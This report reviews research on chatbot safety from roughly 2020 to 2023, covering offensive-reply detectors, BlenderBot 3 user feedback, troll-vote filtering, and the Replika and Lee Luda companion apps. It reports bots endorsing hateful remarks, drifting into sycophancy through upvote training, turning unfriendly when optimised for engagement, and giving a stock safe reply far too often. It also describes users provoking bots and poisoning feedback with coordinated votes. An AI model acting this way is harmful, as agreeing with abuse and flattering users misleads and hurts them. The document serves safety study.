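Even with offensive language, the detectors of the time missed many unsafe messages when they could not rely on swearing as a clue. Dinan and colleagues ran three detectors on 500 messages from the provoked conversations, 217 of which were unsafe. The word list found 15 of the unsafe messages (6.9%), Perspective found 75 (34.6%), and the 2019 classifier found 107 (49.3%). All three received each message without the surrounding conversation.

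In *On the Safety of Conversational Models*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021) studied replies that are harmful only in context. Their dataset, DiaSafety, pairs messages with replies from Reddit, existing datasets and chatbots. Crowd workers first read each reply alone, and the researchers kept only those that looked safe. For three of the five categories of harm, workers then judged the reply together with the message before it. For the other two, the researchers labelled the pairs mostly automatically. The dataset had 11,492 pairs, 5,181 of them harmful. The harmful replies included veiled insults, agreement with toxic remarks, prejudice, disregard for a user's mental health, and medical advice from an unqualified bot. There was no category for sexual messages.

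Random guessing gave an F1 of 50.8, averaged over safe and harmful replies. Perspective scored 40.8 on the reply alone, because it flagged almost nothing, and 58.3 when the preceding message was included. The classifier from Build it Break it Fix it reached only 59.3 and the one trained on provoked conversations 66.5, although both were designed to take context into account. Sun and colleagues suggest that these classifiers learned to rely on the reply's own words, because those were enough to identify so many of the harmful replies in their training data.

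A detector that Sun and colleagues trained on their own data scored 85.7. Detoxify, an existing toxicity classifier, reached only 79.9 after further training on the same data, so its earlier training on openly toxic messages seems to have hindered it. Sun and colleagues recommend two checks in sequence, one for replies that are offensive in themselves and one for replies that become offensive in context. The 85.7 shows that a classifier could learn such cases from suitable examples, but the score needs some caution because the test pairs came from the same collection as the training pairs and the workers who labelled them often disagreed.

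Agreement with an offensive remark is the most common form of the problem, and Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021) traced it to the training data in *Just Say No*. They took 2,000 Reddit threads, half chosen at random and half because a classifier flagged the last comment as offensive. They had DialoGPT and GPT-3, a much larger model from OpenAI, add a reply to each. Five crowd workers per thread labelled which comments were offensive and which agreed with earlier comments.

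Reddit users agreed with 42% of offensive comments but only 13% of safe ones. Baheti and colleagues suspect that people who object to an offensive comment mostly don't reply, so its supporters are overrepresented among those who do. The unspoken objections are missing from the data when a model is trained on the replies. Both bots were almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a safe one.

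Removing offensive phrases from the training data had reduced DialoGPT's profanity more than its offensiveness. DialoGPT gave fewer offensive replies than GPT-3 (179 against 389 out of 2,000), but only 3% of its offensive replies contained profanity, compared with 40% of GPT-3's and 66% of those by Reddit users. A word list would therefore have missed nearly all of DialoGPT's offensive replies.

The researchers then tested several bots on 250 threads that ended in an offensive comment, and two people judged the replies. BlenderBot gave the fewest offensive replies (13.6%) but agreed with the offensive comment the most (26.0%), often opening with a phrase like "I know right?" DialoGPT's replies were offensive 26.0% of the time and agreed with the comment 21.2% of the time. This report counts going along with abuse as harm, so at least a quarter of BlenderBot's replies were harmful, nearly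 twice the share that the judges called offensive. Sun and colleagues found the same weakness in BlenderBot and thought its training in empathy might be responsible.

To reduce agreement, Baheti and colleagues trained DialoGPT further on replies that were neutral towards the comment before them. Agreement fell from 21.2% to 17.2% and offensive replies from 26.0% to 18.4%. The gains were modest, perhaps partly because the researchers had to choose the neutral replies with an unreliable classifier. Their best detector of offensive language had an F1 of 71 over all comments, but only 49 on DialoGPT's replies. A detector's score on human writing can therefore greatly overstate its accuracy on a bot's replies.

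Dinan and colleagues also found that small changes in wording altered a bot's response. They gave each bot three versions of 170 hateful claims about groups of people, such as "X are Y" and "I think X are Y". BlenderBot strongly agreed with one version of a claim and mildly disagreed with another. For 43% of the claims, the classifier trained on provoked conversations did not give all three of BlenderBot's replies the same label. Someone who tests a bot with only one phrasing may therefore see it refuse to endorse a claim that it would agree with if the wording were different.

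### How real users abuse chatbots

A two-stage system also checks what the user writes. The training data for this check may have a different fault, since most of it came from people arguing on websites or from paid attackers. For *ConvAbuse*, Cercas Curry and colleagues collected messages that members of the public had sent to three working systems: the Alexa Prize bot Alana, a Facebook Messenger bot that promoted carbon offsets for flights, and a version of the old therapist program ELIZA. Eight gender studies students labelled 6,837 messages after seeing the preceding turns, and at least three of them labelled each message.

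The researchers picked Alana and ELIZA conversations that were likely to contain abuse, so the overall share of labels that marked abuse, 20%, does not show how common abuse normally is. They labelled everything that users sent to the carbon-offset bot, which talks about flight emissions, and 6.7% of those labels marked abuse.

Users aimed 92% of the abuse at the bot, whereas in a comparable Twitter dataset only 47% targeted the person being addressed. Sexual harassment was the largest category, at 40% of abuse labels, followed by sexism at 19% and insults to the bot's intelligence at 12%. Attacks on people's origin, disability or sexual orientation are common on Twitter but made up less than 1% of all labels here. Alana, which had a female name and voice, received significantly more sexual harassment than the other two bots.

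The practical consequences were smaller than these differences suggest. A classifier trained on *ConvAbuse* scored an F1 of 88.9 on messages held back from training, averaged over abusive and harmless ones. The same design trained on Wikipedia comments scored 88.4 but needed about 40 times as many examples. When the number of Wikipedia comments was similar to the number of *ConvAbuse* examples, it scored 83.7. Trained on tweets, it scored only 37.6. Real conversations with bots were therefore more efficient training data, but enough data from other sources could largely replace them.

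In this task, the best classifier did as well on single messages as it did with the previous turns included, presumably because the annotators judged only 16% of the abuse to be implicit. The replies in DiaSafety, by contrast, had passed a check for anything openly offensive. A developer could therefore expect a classifier to be considerably better at checking users' messages than at checking the bot's replies.

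*ConvAbuse* also shows a gap in the provoked conversations used to train the best classifier. Sexual harassment was the most common kind of abuse from real users, but the crowd workers of Xu and colleagues relied mainly on hate speech, personal attacks and veiled offence. The labelling scheme had no separate category for sexual remarks and grouped them with swearing under profanity.

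## 2021 to 2023: what user reports and corrections achieved

### Telling a bot that it has given offence

The simplest way for users to correct a chatbot is to tell it that it has said something wrong. In 2021 chatbots often responded by attacking the user or ignoring the complaint. In an example from *SaFeRDialogues* (Ung, Xu and Boureau, 2021), someone objects that it is sexist to say women belong in the kitchen, and BlenderBot replies that this is biology, not sexism, because men are stronger. Ung and colleagues trace such replies to the defensive way people on Reddit often respond to criticism.

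To teach a better response, the researchers took 7,049 excerpts from the provoked conversations of 2020. Each excerpt had four messages and ended in an unsafe one, written by either the bot or the crowd worker. One group of workers wrote objections to the last message. Another group wrote polite answers that acknowledged the objection without arguing. Other workers checked the results, and 7,881 of the 11,246 answers passed.

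Ung and colleagues then trained BlenderBot and DialoGPT further on equal parts of these exchanges and ordinary friendly conversation. Without the ordinary conversation, the models would have learned to apologise constantly. In one trial, though, the ordinary conversations came with short descriptions of the speakers and the new exchanges did not, so the model could treat a missing description as a sign that someone had complained. It used the word "sorry" in 25% of its replies to ordinary conversation, and only 40% of those replies made sense.

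With the better mixture, BlenderBot apologised in about 90% of its replies to objections, up from 19%. Crowd workers compared pairs of replies and chose the one more likely to lead to a civil conversation. They preferred the retrained bot to the original in 83% of comparisons, and to BlenderBot with a two-stage system in 81%. The two-stage system ignored objections more than any other system because its standard response to trouble was to change the subject. Workers still classed nearly 10% of its replies as attacks. In ordinary chat, they found the retrained bot about as engaging as the original.

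The apologies were repetitive and easy to trigger by mistake. Five stock sentences made up 85% of the retrained bot's replies to objections. When a user remarked that denying women the vote was sexist, the bot apologised as if the user had accused it.

A more serious limitation is that apologising did not change the bot's behaviour. The most common apology promised to "reflect on that", but Ung and colleagues acknowledge that the bot would go on making the same mistake. They rated single replies to objections and did not measure how often the bot offended again later in the conversation, which would be the most useful figure for a user who has asked a bot to stop.

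### BlenderBot 3 in public

In August 2022 Meta, Facebook's parent company, opened a much larger bot to adults in the United States. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a model with 175 billion parameters that could search the internet and remember facts about its user. The model's training data included the SaFeRDialogues exchanges.

Users could give any reply a thumbs up or thumbs down. A thumbs down opened a menu of reasons: off topic or ignoring the user, nonsensical or incorrect, rude or inappropriate, spam, or something else. The bot then apologised with a prepared sentence and sometimes asked what it should have said instead.

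User reports were a backstop for replies that got past the other safeguards. BlenderBot 3 was a two-stage system that changed the subject when its classifier or a list of offensive keywords flagged a message. The classifier was trained partly on the provoked conversations. Separate checks covered self-harm and medical topics. BlenderBot 2 had used baked-in safety, but Shuster and colleagues chose a separate classifier for BlenderBot 3 because that approach had done better in the 2020 tests.

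In its 2022 launch announcement, Meta AI presented BlenderBot 3 as a bot designed to improve through conversation with the public. The public model did not change as people used it, but Meta planned to collect feedback and retrain it in large batches. This gave the researchers a chance to remove hostile material first, a safeguard that Microsoft's Tay had lacked.

Without its filters, BlenderBot 3 did better than the original BlenderBot on quick safety checks when messages were harmless, but worse when they were hostile. The checks flagged 1.1% of its replies to harmless messages, compared with 2.8% of the original's. They flagged 27.8% of its replies to offensive messages that people had written to provoke a bot, compared with 16.1% of the original's.

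Within days of the launch of Meta's chatbot, journalists were publishing its offensive replies. ABC17 News' *It didn't take long for Meta's new chatbot to say something offensive* mentions reports of anti-Semitic remarks. Fortune (2022) quoted Meta's earlier warning that the bot could still be rude or offensive. Joelle Pineau, who led fundamental AI research at Meta, called the replies painful to see but defended the public test. She said users had flagged only 0.11% of the bot's responses as inappropriate. That figure measures how often users chose the menu option to flag a reply, which can be very different from how often the replies were inappropriate.

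### How many inappropriate replies users flagged

In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) analysed 227,637 conversations that users had agreed to share between 5 August and 17 November 2022. About 31% of users gave at least one thumbs up or down, and 19% of conversations contained one. The researchers also had crowd workers judge a sample of about 13,000 messages from users and the bot, which made it possible to compare users' ratings with crowd workers' judgements. Three workers judged each message, and the majority decided.

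| | All conversations | Ordinary | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot replies | 2,762,243 | 1,962,639 | 799,604 |
| Inappropriate according to crowd workers (%) | 1.1 | 0.59 | 2.4 |
| Flagged as inappropriate by users (%) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Flagged replies that crowd workers called good (%) | 45.8 | 44.0 | 50.0 |

The 1.1% is the rate that remained after the classifier and the keyword list had acted. It is about ten times the rate of user flags.

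These figures give a rough estimate of the flags' recall, the share of inappropriate replies that users reported:

- Inappropriate replies: 1.1% of 2,762,243, or about 30,400.
- Replies that users flagged as inappropriate: 2,272. Crowd workers judged 54% of these to be bad for any reason, or about 1,230.
- Recall: at most 1,230 out of 30,400, or about 4%.

The estimate treats the crowd workers' verdicts as correct and their sample as representative. The sample probably contained fewer than 100 inappropriate bot replies, so chance alone could have shifted the 1.1% by about a quarter in either direction. The 4% is an upper limit because some of the 1,230 replies may have been bad in another way, such as being off topic. But it covers only the "rude or inappropriate" option, and an offended user may have chosen another reason. The paper's figures for flags are also slightly inconsistent, since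 it elsewhere gives the flagged share as 0.1007%, which would be about 2,780 replies and would raise the limit to 5%.

Users flagged the same share of replies in ordinary and adversarial conversations, although inappropriate replies were four times as common in the adversarial ones. By the same calculation, users flagged at most about 9% of inappropriate replies in ordinary conversations and 2% in adversarial ones. People trying to provoke a bot have little reason to report it when they succeed.

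Users seldom reported bad replies of any kind, not just offensive ones. Crowd workers judged 16.9% of the bot's replies to be bad, mostly because they made no sense or ignored what the user had just said. Users gave a dislike of any kind to only about 6% of these.

The division between ordinary and adversarial conversations is also approximate. Xu and colleagues called a conversation adversarial if the public bot's classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages, so the "ordinary" group includes some users who were occasionally hostile. When they lowered the limit to 1%, the share of inappropriate replies in the remaining ordinary conversations fell from 0.59% to 0.3%, or about one reply in 330. The lower figure is the better guide to what a civil user could expect.

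Publicity affected who used the bot. During a small trial before the launch, Xu and colleagues saw far fewer adversarial conversations. After the news coverage, many users wanted to talk about divisive politics, Facebook and Meta's chief executive. The remaining rate of harmful replies in one release may therefore not apply to the next, even if the bot stays the same.

### When users and crowd workers disagree

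Crowd workers saw nothing wrong with 46% of the replies that users had flagged as inappropriate. Hostile users who flagged good replies to mislead the researchers explain only part of this, since the figure was 44% even in ordinary conversations. Some users may have chosen the wrong option or flagged a reply as a joke. Others may have been right that the reply was inappropriate in their conversation. If so, more than 54% of the flags were correct, and crowd workers would also have missed some unwelcome replies that nobody flagged.

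The level of agreement also depends on the counting method. Shuster and colleagues had earlier found that crowd workers agreed with 79% of users' dislikes, in a test that used a smaller version of the bot and counted a reply as disliked if at least one of three workers disliked it.

Xu and colleagues next compared learning from users with learning from crowd workers. They trained several reward models to predict whether people would call a reply good or bad, and tested them on messages that three crowd workers had rated the same way.

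| Training data | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| User votes | 80.7 |
| User votes after removing unreliable users | 82.0 |
| Crowd workers' labels | 88.8 |
| Crowd workers' labels and filtered user votes | 89.2 |

Users supplied 94,428 votes and crowd workers supplied 22,928 labels. In a separate comparison, a model trained on fewer than 2,000 crowd labels reached 82.5%, slightly better than one trained on all the votes set aside for training. Adding the votes to the crowd labels helped when there were few labels but made almost no difference when there were many.

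The test favoured the crowd workers, because crowd workers also supplied the correct answers. A model trained on user votes might better predict what users would like. The reward model still learned from user votes most of what it learned from crowd labels, and the votes cost the developer almost nothing.

### Filtering out hostile or careless users

Some users vote dishonestly, and a developer usually can't tell from a single vote. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) therefore used a four-step method that looks at each user's whole record.

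1. Divide the votes into several parts.
2. For each part, train a classifier on the others and use it to predict the votes in that part.
3. For each user, calculate the share of votes that conflict with the predictions.
4. Discard every vote from users whose share exceeds a limit.

A variant also discards individual votes that conflict with the predictions, even if the user seems mostly honest. Another variant gives each vote a trust score:

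trust = α × (agreement for this vote) + (1 − α) × (average agreement for the user's other votes)

Here agreement is the probability that the classifier gives to the user's label, and α sets the weight of the single vote. An unusual vote can pass this test if the user has a good record, but may fail if the record is bad.

Ju and colleagues tested the methods with simulated users who each labelled about ten messages as safe or unsafe. In the mixed groups, half the users were honest and half were "trolls". Ordinary trolls gave the wrong label 80% of the time. "Gaslight trolls" submitted only subtly offensive messages and labelled all of them safe. The table gives the error rate of a classifier trained on the data that remained after filtering.

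| Filter | Honest users only (%) | Half ordinary trolls (%) | Half gaslight trolls (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 31 | 21 |
| Remove suspicious labels | 5 | 19 | 31 |
| Remove suspicious users | 6 | 23 | 38 |
| Remove both | 5 | 12 | 28 |
| Perfect removal of troll labels | 4 | 8 | 5 |

Removing both suspicious users and suspicious labels worked best against ordinary trolls and did little damage when everyone was honest. Removing only users was too drastic because it also threw away the trolls' correct labels. The trust score, which is not in the table, left an error rate of 15% with ordinary trolls.

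All of these filters made things worse against gaslight trolls. Ju and colleagues suggest that the classifier had no correctly labelled examples of these trolls' subtle messages to learn from. A group could exploit this weakness by coordinating its votes to praise a bot's veiled insults.

In the BlenderBot 3 data, removing unreliable users raised the reward model's accuracy by only 1.3 percentage points. The simulation probably had far more hostile users than the real data. Xu and colleagues concluded that much of the feedback was genuine even in adversarial conversations. Ordinary disagreement and a shortage of votes seem to have been bigger problems than sabotage.

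The filter treats repeated disagreement with the predicted vote as a sign of unreliability, so it could also discard the votes of users with unusual preferences, such as someone who consistently objects to flirtation that most users enjoy. Ju and colleagues did not test this case.

### Learning from bad examples

Standard training teaches a model to imitate text, so a thumbs down is hard to use directly. Xu and colleagues used a method called the Cringe loss, which Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The CRINGE Loss*, had developed to train on bad replies as well as good ones. For good replies, the penalty is the usual one for failing to predict the next word. For each word of a bad reply, the program draws an alternative at random from the few words that the model considers most likely, leaving out the bad word itself. It then applies the penalty

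log(1 + exp(s_bad − s_alt))

where s_bad and s_alt are the model's scores for the two words before the program converts them to probabilities. If the bad word scores two points above the alternative, the penalty is 2.13, and if it scores two points below, the penalty is 0.13. Training therefore pushes the bad word below words that the model already finds plausible.

The procedure can be repeated: after each round of training, the model writes new replies, a classifier labels them good or bad, and the model trains on those too. Adolphs and colleagues tested this on a 400-million-parameter BlenderBot that had to answer toxic comments from Wikipedia. The share of safe replies rose from 59.4% to 94.5% after one round and 99.9% after repeated training. The classifier that judged the replies had also labelled the training examples, which probably inflated the result, but a test with Perspective,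 a separate detector, supported the improvement. Adolphs and colleagues assumed that labels were honest and warned that real users might supply false ones.

### Better replies, but not safer ones

Xu and colleagues first tried this method on a three-billion-parameter version of BlenderBot 3. They measured quality as the share of replies that the reward model predicted people would call good. The original model scored 83.3%. Training it to imitate users' own messages lowered the score to 79.0%, partly because many of those messages were poor or toxic. Using the users' votes directly raised the score only to 85.1%, because so few replies had votes. Using a reward model trained on the votes to label every reply in the data raised it to 89.5%. The fuller reward model, also trained on crowd labels and safety data, raised it to 90.4%.

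The researchers measured safety by having each version continue conversations from the public test, with no separate classifier to block its replies. They called a conversation "hardest" if the public bot's classifier had flagged at least 5% of the messages and the reward model had rated BlenderBot 3's original reply as bad.

| Training | Quality score (%) | Safe in ordinary conversations (%) | Safe in the hardest conversations (%) |
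|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.3 | 98.2 | 64.2 |
| General good and bad labels | 90.4 | 97.8 | 59.8 |
| The same, plus unsafe replies as bad examples | 71.3 | 98.0 | 64.8 |
| The same labels, plus one fixed safe reply | 39.7 | 100 | 99.4 |
| The same labels, plus varied safe replies | 87.7 | 100 | 99.4 |
| As above, with a penalty for needless safe replies | 90.4 | 100 | 99.6 |

Training on general labels made the replies better but no safer. The fall from 64.2% to 59.8% may be chance, since there were only about 500 test conversations at each level, judging by the percentages. But safety clearly did not improve as quality did. Xu and colleagues suggest that the reward model mixed safety with many other qualities, and that some of the replies it classed as good were unsafe. Inappropriate replies were also a small share of the bad ones, so training could improve the replies far more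 by making them coherent and relevant.

Marking unsafe replies as bad examples didn't help much either, although the Cringe loss had succeeded in the earlier experiment. The model often became incoherent. Xu and colleagues think it had learned what to avoid without seeing enough examples of what to say instead.

Those examples came from baked-in safety, which replaces unsafe replies in the training data with safe ones. Using a single fixed reply as the replacement made the model safe but nearly useless, because it gave that reply far too often. The researchers then wrote several templates in which the bot named the subject of the user's last message, said that talking about it seemed sensitive, and suggested another. Finally, they used the Cringe loss to discourage these replies in safe conversations. The resulting model kept the full gain in quality and gave safe replies in more than 99%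 of the hardest conversations.

The team used its own classifier both to select unsafe examples for training and to judge the replies. A model could therefore score well while keeping faults that the classifier missed. A prepared change of subject also passes a classifier easily, even if it is a poor answer to a particular user. The result is strong evidence that targeted training changed the model's behaviour, but people might have judged fewer than 99% of the replies safe.

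### The retrained classifier and BlenderBot 3x

Xu and colleagues also used the public conversations to improve the classifier that screened messages. Retraining it with labelled examples from the deployment raised its F1 for unsafe deployment messages from 51.4 to 98.4. Its scores on three older tests hardly changed, but its score on the attacks that crowd workers invented for Build it Break it Fix it fell from 86.2 to 78.7.

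The jump from 51 to 98 overstates the general improvement. The old classifier had been running during the public test, so the unsafe replies in the data were ones it had already missed. The labelled messages also came from both users and the bot, and crowd workers found 10.3% of users' messages inappropriate, against 1.1% of the bot's. A high score on this mixture may not reflect how well the classifier catches the bot's unsafe replies. Even so, the new classifier could recognise many unsafe messages like those that real users and the bot produced.

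Xu and colleagues trained the full-size successor, BlenderBot 3x, in three rounds with the Cringe loss, using the reward model and the retrained classifier to label replies. They discarded good examples from users who had also written unsafe messages. Crowd workers then judged replies in 213 conversations that had been safe up to that point.

| Model | Good replies (%) | Inappropriate replies (%) |
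|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 3 | 85.3 | 1.3 |
| After one round | 88.7 | 1.3 |
| After two rounds | 90.9 | 0.6 |
| After three rounds (BlenderBot 3x) | 94.4 | 0.4 |

The gain in quality is convincing. The fall in inappropriate replies rests on a handful of judgements, and two models that Xu and colleagues built on Llama, a different language model from Meta, managed 0.6% and 0.9% without any of the deployment data. (They gave fewer good replies overall.)

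The crowd workers did not rate the full-size model in hostile conversations, where BlenderBot 3 had performed worst. The paper's description of the full-size model's training doesn't mention the baked-in replies that had worked well in the small model. The evidence that the new methods made the bot safer under provocation therefore comes from the small models and an automatic judge.

Xu and colleagues also tried BlenderBot 3x on the public website. Users flagged 0.07% of its replies as inappropriate, compared with 0.15% for BlenderBot 3 with the same retrained classifier. The comparison covered only 957 conversations, which would have produced about a dozen flags if they were of the usual length. Because there were so few flags, and users reported so few of the inappropriate replies they received, the difference is weak evidence that BlenderBot 3x was safer.

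### What users reveal without voting

Because few users vote, developers may prefer to learn from all users' behavior, such as whether they keep talking. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023), Pang, Roller and colleagues tried this with 3.1 million BlenderBot replies. They trained classifiers to predict several signs of a satisfied user. For each new message, the bot wrote 20 candidate replies and sent the one with the highest score.

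| Signal used to choose replies | Lead over the original in crowd workers' preferences (points) | Controversial replies (%) | Unfriendly replies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original bot) | – | 17.0 | 9.0 |
| The user answers at all | −1.0 | 24.5 | 12.5 |
| The user writes at least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0 | 12.5 |
| The user writes at least 5 words and sounds joyful | +9.5 | 8.5 | 6.0 |

(A language model, GPT-3.5, identified the controversial and unfriendly replies. It agreed with the researchers' own judgements more than 90% of the time.)

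Choosing replies that kept people talking made the bot more controversial and unfriendly, perhaps because a provoked user is likely to answer back. The signal based on long user answers is more troubling because crowd workers preferred its replies overall even though more of them were unfriendly, so a developer who looked only at preferences would have missed the problem. Choosing replies that made users sound joyful halved the controversial ones, although Pang and colleagues note that this could also discourage serious conversation about injustice or misfortune.

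Written complaints carry more information than silence or a thumbs down, but researchers disagree about how useful they are for training. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reports that training on feedback from real conversations improved results on one standard test but not on a harder one. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that automatic evaluation hides much of the benefit. They asked two language models to revise answers that users had criticised, with and without the criticism. The larger model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the criticism and 70% without it. The smaller one fixed it in 53% and 26%.

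When only the revision that used the criticism fixed the problem, an automatic judge preferred that revision 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. A team that relies on such a judge could wrongly conclude that user feedback is useless. The success rates for real conversations are uncertain because another automatic judge was used to determine whether each problem was fixed, and its verdicts agreed only weakly with human judgments.

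The experiment concerned mistakes in answers rather than harmful replies. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also removed complaints that reflected one user's preferences, such as a request for a vegan recipe, because they wanted lessons that applied to everyone. A request to stop flirting could easily be removed for the same reason. A developer learns little from it about what other users want, but the bot still has to obey it in that conversation.

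## 2017 to 2023: companion apps combine all three safeguards

A request to stop flirting is hardest to handle in an app that sells flirtation, because one user may have paid for a message that another would find repellent. Replika has been in the major app stores since November 2017 and had more than 10 million registered users by October 2024, according to *AI-induced Sexual Harassment* (Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi, 2025). Each user designs a character and talks to it by text or voice. The character can play a friend, sibling, mentor or romantic partner. *Replika*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, lists the romantic role as part of the paid version.

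Luka, the San Francisco company that makes Replika, described its safeguards in an undated post, *Creating a safe Replika experience*. The post probably dates from early 2023, because Luka mentions ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, and says it hopes to adopt a fuller version of ChatGPT's training method. The post is good evidence of how Luka designed the system but much weaker evidence of how well it worked.

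### Cleaned data and curated answers

Replika's language model learned from more than 100 million dialogues. Luka at first took them from open web data and later added user feedback. Luka looked for harmful material "through crowdsourcing and classification algorithms", and deleted or edited what it found. Editing, unlike deletion, leaves the model an example of how to answer a difficult message. Luka does not say how much it removed, or how it divided the work between people and classifiers.

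Luka then trained the model further on several hundred sample answers it had prepared on subjects it wanted the bot to handle well, including racism, sexism, violence, sexual abuse and data privacy. These taught the bot to stand up for itself and to call discrimination unacceptable, while leaving room for the conversation to continue. The set was smaller than the 7,881 approved answers that Ung and colleagues had collected to teach bots to respond to criticism.

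Luka said this worked "reasonably well in short contexts" but was not a complete solution. That is a serious limit for a companion, since people may talk to one for months. The answers may also have taught the bot to condemn sexual abuse as a subject without teaching it to notice when its own advances are unwelcome.

### Five labels for every message

While the app is running, a content classifier gives each message, from the user or the bot, one of five labels: safe, unsafe, romantic, insult or self-harm. Replika's description implies roughly this sequence:

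1. During training, the classifier labels the model's candidate replies, and Luka filters out harmful or inappropriate ones so that the model learns to avoid them.
2. In a live conversation, the classifier labels what the user has just written.
3. If the label is self-harm, the program does not let the model write freely. It picks a reply from a set that Luka's staff prepared, which may ask what triggered the feelings, check that the person is safe and give hotline numbers.
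4. For other messages, the label helps the system to judge the context and generate a suitable answer. The answer also depends on other factors, such as the relationship between the user and the bot.
5. The bot's own messages get labels too.

This differs from the two-stage systems that Xu and colleagues tested, in which a flagged draft never reached the user. Luka does not say whether its live system blocks a reply labelled unsafe or only takes the label into account.

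"Romantic" is a separate label from "unsafe". Luka evidently meant to allow some romantic messages, and PC Gamer's *A chatbot with roots in a dead artist's memorial* reports that the app also allowed sexually explicit ones until February 2023. When such a message reached someone who did not want it, the classifier might have labelled it correctly. The mistake would then lie in the rule about who should receive romantic messages, so a better classifier would not correct it, and testing the classifier's recall for "unsafe" messages would not reveal it.

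The rule depends partly on the relationship setting, which is a crude substitute for consent. The setting may show that a user chose a friend rather than a partner, but it can't show that someone with a romantic partner wants to talk about a funeral today. The labels don't help much with this, because "please stop" is presumably labelled safe, and a system that used only the label would treat a refusal like any other safe message, although the model does also receive the text.

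Each message also gets only one label, so a degrading sexual remark could count as romantic, insulting or unsafe. "Romantic" might cover anything from "I missed you" to explicit description. Luka doesn't define the labels, so an outsider can't tell how it applied them.

Children are a separate case because no relationship setting makes a sexual message to a child acceptable. Luka limited the app to adults and asked users to confirm their age. If a user mentioned being underage, the system either asked for their date of birth again or temporarily suspended their access. A child who gave a false date and never mentioned their age could pass both checks.

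### What votes teach a companion

Replika users could give any reply a thumbs up or down, or mark it as offensive or meaningless. Luka used this feedback to fine-tune the model. On its help page, Replika tells users who get a hostile message to tap it, choose "Report a problem" and add a short comment. The company can learn more about what went wrong from a comment such as "hostile message" than from a thumbs down. Replika also warns on the page that unexpected replies may still occur.

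Luka acknowledged the main weakness of the votes, which is that people upvote replies that agree with them. A model that learns from upvotes may therefore favor likable replies over accurate ones and agree too much, even with a controversial statement that the user made out of anger, out of curiosity or to manipulate it. Luka also designed the model to align with the person it is talking to, which adds to this tendency. If a user writes "I'm not good enough", Replika may agree, when a friend would have offered comfort.

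Training a bot on user upvotes could quickly make it more likely to agree with users. Suppose that half of its replies agree with the user and half don't, and that users upvote 10% of the agreeing replies and 5% of the others. Two thirds of the upvoted replies then agree with the user. If the developer trains the bot to reproduce that mixture and collects votes again, agreeing replies make up 80% of the next set of upvotes, and 89% after another round. This can happen even if every user votes honestly. Real training mixes votes with other data, so the shift would be slower, but it would go in the same direction unless something else corrected it.

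Letting users flag replies as offensive is a poor way to correct a bot, because someone who makes a hateful remark is unlikely to object when the bot agrees. The makeup of the user base can add to the bias. Namvarpour and colleagues cite research suggesting that Replika's main users are young men, a group more inclined than others to start offensive conversations with chatbots. The researchers argue that a bot trained on this group's feedback may serve other users poorly.

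Luka also proposed a "Relationship Bond" that would measure how people treated their Replikas and reward kindness, partly so that future models would learn from more respectful conversations. This could reduce harmful replies that users provoked but would do little about unprompted advances.

### Measuring success without an error rate

Luka first checked whether retraining on the curated answers had made the model more likely to give a safe response, and reports that it had. It then ran A/B tests, in which some users get the old version and others get the new one. Among other things, it measured whether users marked fewer replies as offensive. Luka says that its better models tended to receive fewer offensive flags and its worse ones more "meaningless" flags.

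An app this large can detect small changes this way. Suppose users flag 0.10% of replies, as they did with BlenderBot 3, and a new version lowers this to 0.08%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance, the test would need about 350,000 replies from each version, more than a small laboratory study could collect. This assumes that each reply is an independent observation.

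But a fall in flags does not show how many harmful replies remain, since users report so few of them. Flags could even fall while harmful replies increase, because a model that agrees more with its users will probably offend them less, even if it endorses more of their hateful remarks.

In Replika's post, Luka does not state the classifier's precision or recall, the share of replies that were harmful before or after the extra training, or the size of any improvement in the A/B tests. It acknowledges that positive feedback doesn't always mean a reply is safe. On this evidence, the safeguards may have removed most harmful replies or only a modest share.

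### Lee Luda's withdrawal and return

The South Korean start-up Scatter Lab published a figure after its companion chatbot failed in public. It launched the chatbot, Lee Luda, whose persona was a 20-year-old female student, on Facebook Messenger on 23 December 2020. South Korea's privacy regulator found that Luda chose each reply from about 100 million messages that women in their twenties had written on KakaoTalk, a messaging app, according to Yonhap's *Developer of AI chatbot service fined for massive personal data breach* (2021).

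Scatter Lab had tested its chatbot Luda for about six months with some 2,000 people. Staff picked out biased and violent words from those conversations and banned Luda from using them. Chief executive Kim Jong-youn told Chea (2021), in *Lee Lu-da 2.0*, that this "was insufficient" because 820,000 people then talked to Luda and found many more ways to draw discriminatory remarks from it.

Members of online forums exchanged instructions for making Luda talk about sex. The Korea Herald's *CEO says controversial AI chatbot 'Luda' will socialize in time* (2021) reports that when asked about lesbians, the bot replied that it really hated them and found them disgusting. A reply like this can be hateful without containing a slur. A sentence like "I really hate them" could have been a harmless complaint about mosquitoes in its original conversation, and become hateful only when a program used it to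 answer a different question. Scatter Lab could therefore have missed it even by checking all 100 million messages one at a time.

Kim wrote on the company's blog on 8 January 2021 that keyword filters could not stop every inappropriate conversation. He rejected the comparison with Microsoft's Tay because Luda did not learn immediately from what users typed. Oh's *Navigating Gendered Anthropomorphism in AI Ethics* agrees on this point and traces the hate speech to the data Luda had before its release.

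Scatter Lab suspended Luda a few days after Kim's post, partly because of the offensive replies and partly because the company had used private messages without proper consent. The regulator later fined it for using the messages. The company erased the old data and rebuilt the bot. Three people then checked each item of training data for discrimination, following a written guideline. Kim said that even "I don't like that person" can be discriminatory or not, depending on the context.

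The new version of Luda was released to the public on 27 October 2022 and wrote its own sentences. Scatter Lab had added a model to detect abuse by users and a system to penalise it. By late 2023 the detector covered sexual, aggressive and biased messages, and Luda either avoided answering them or sent a prepared reply, according to Asia Economy's *Friendly Art Major Oppa and Counseling... Scatter Lab Creates 'Best Friend' AI*. For example, it might answer an attack on a minority with "Isn't that a prejudice?"

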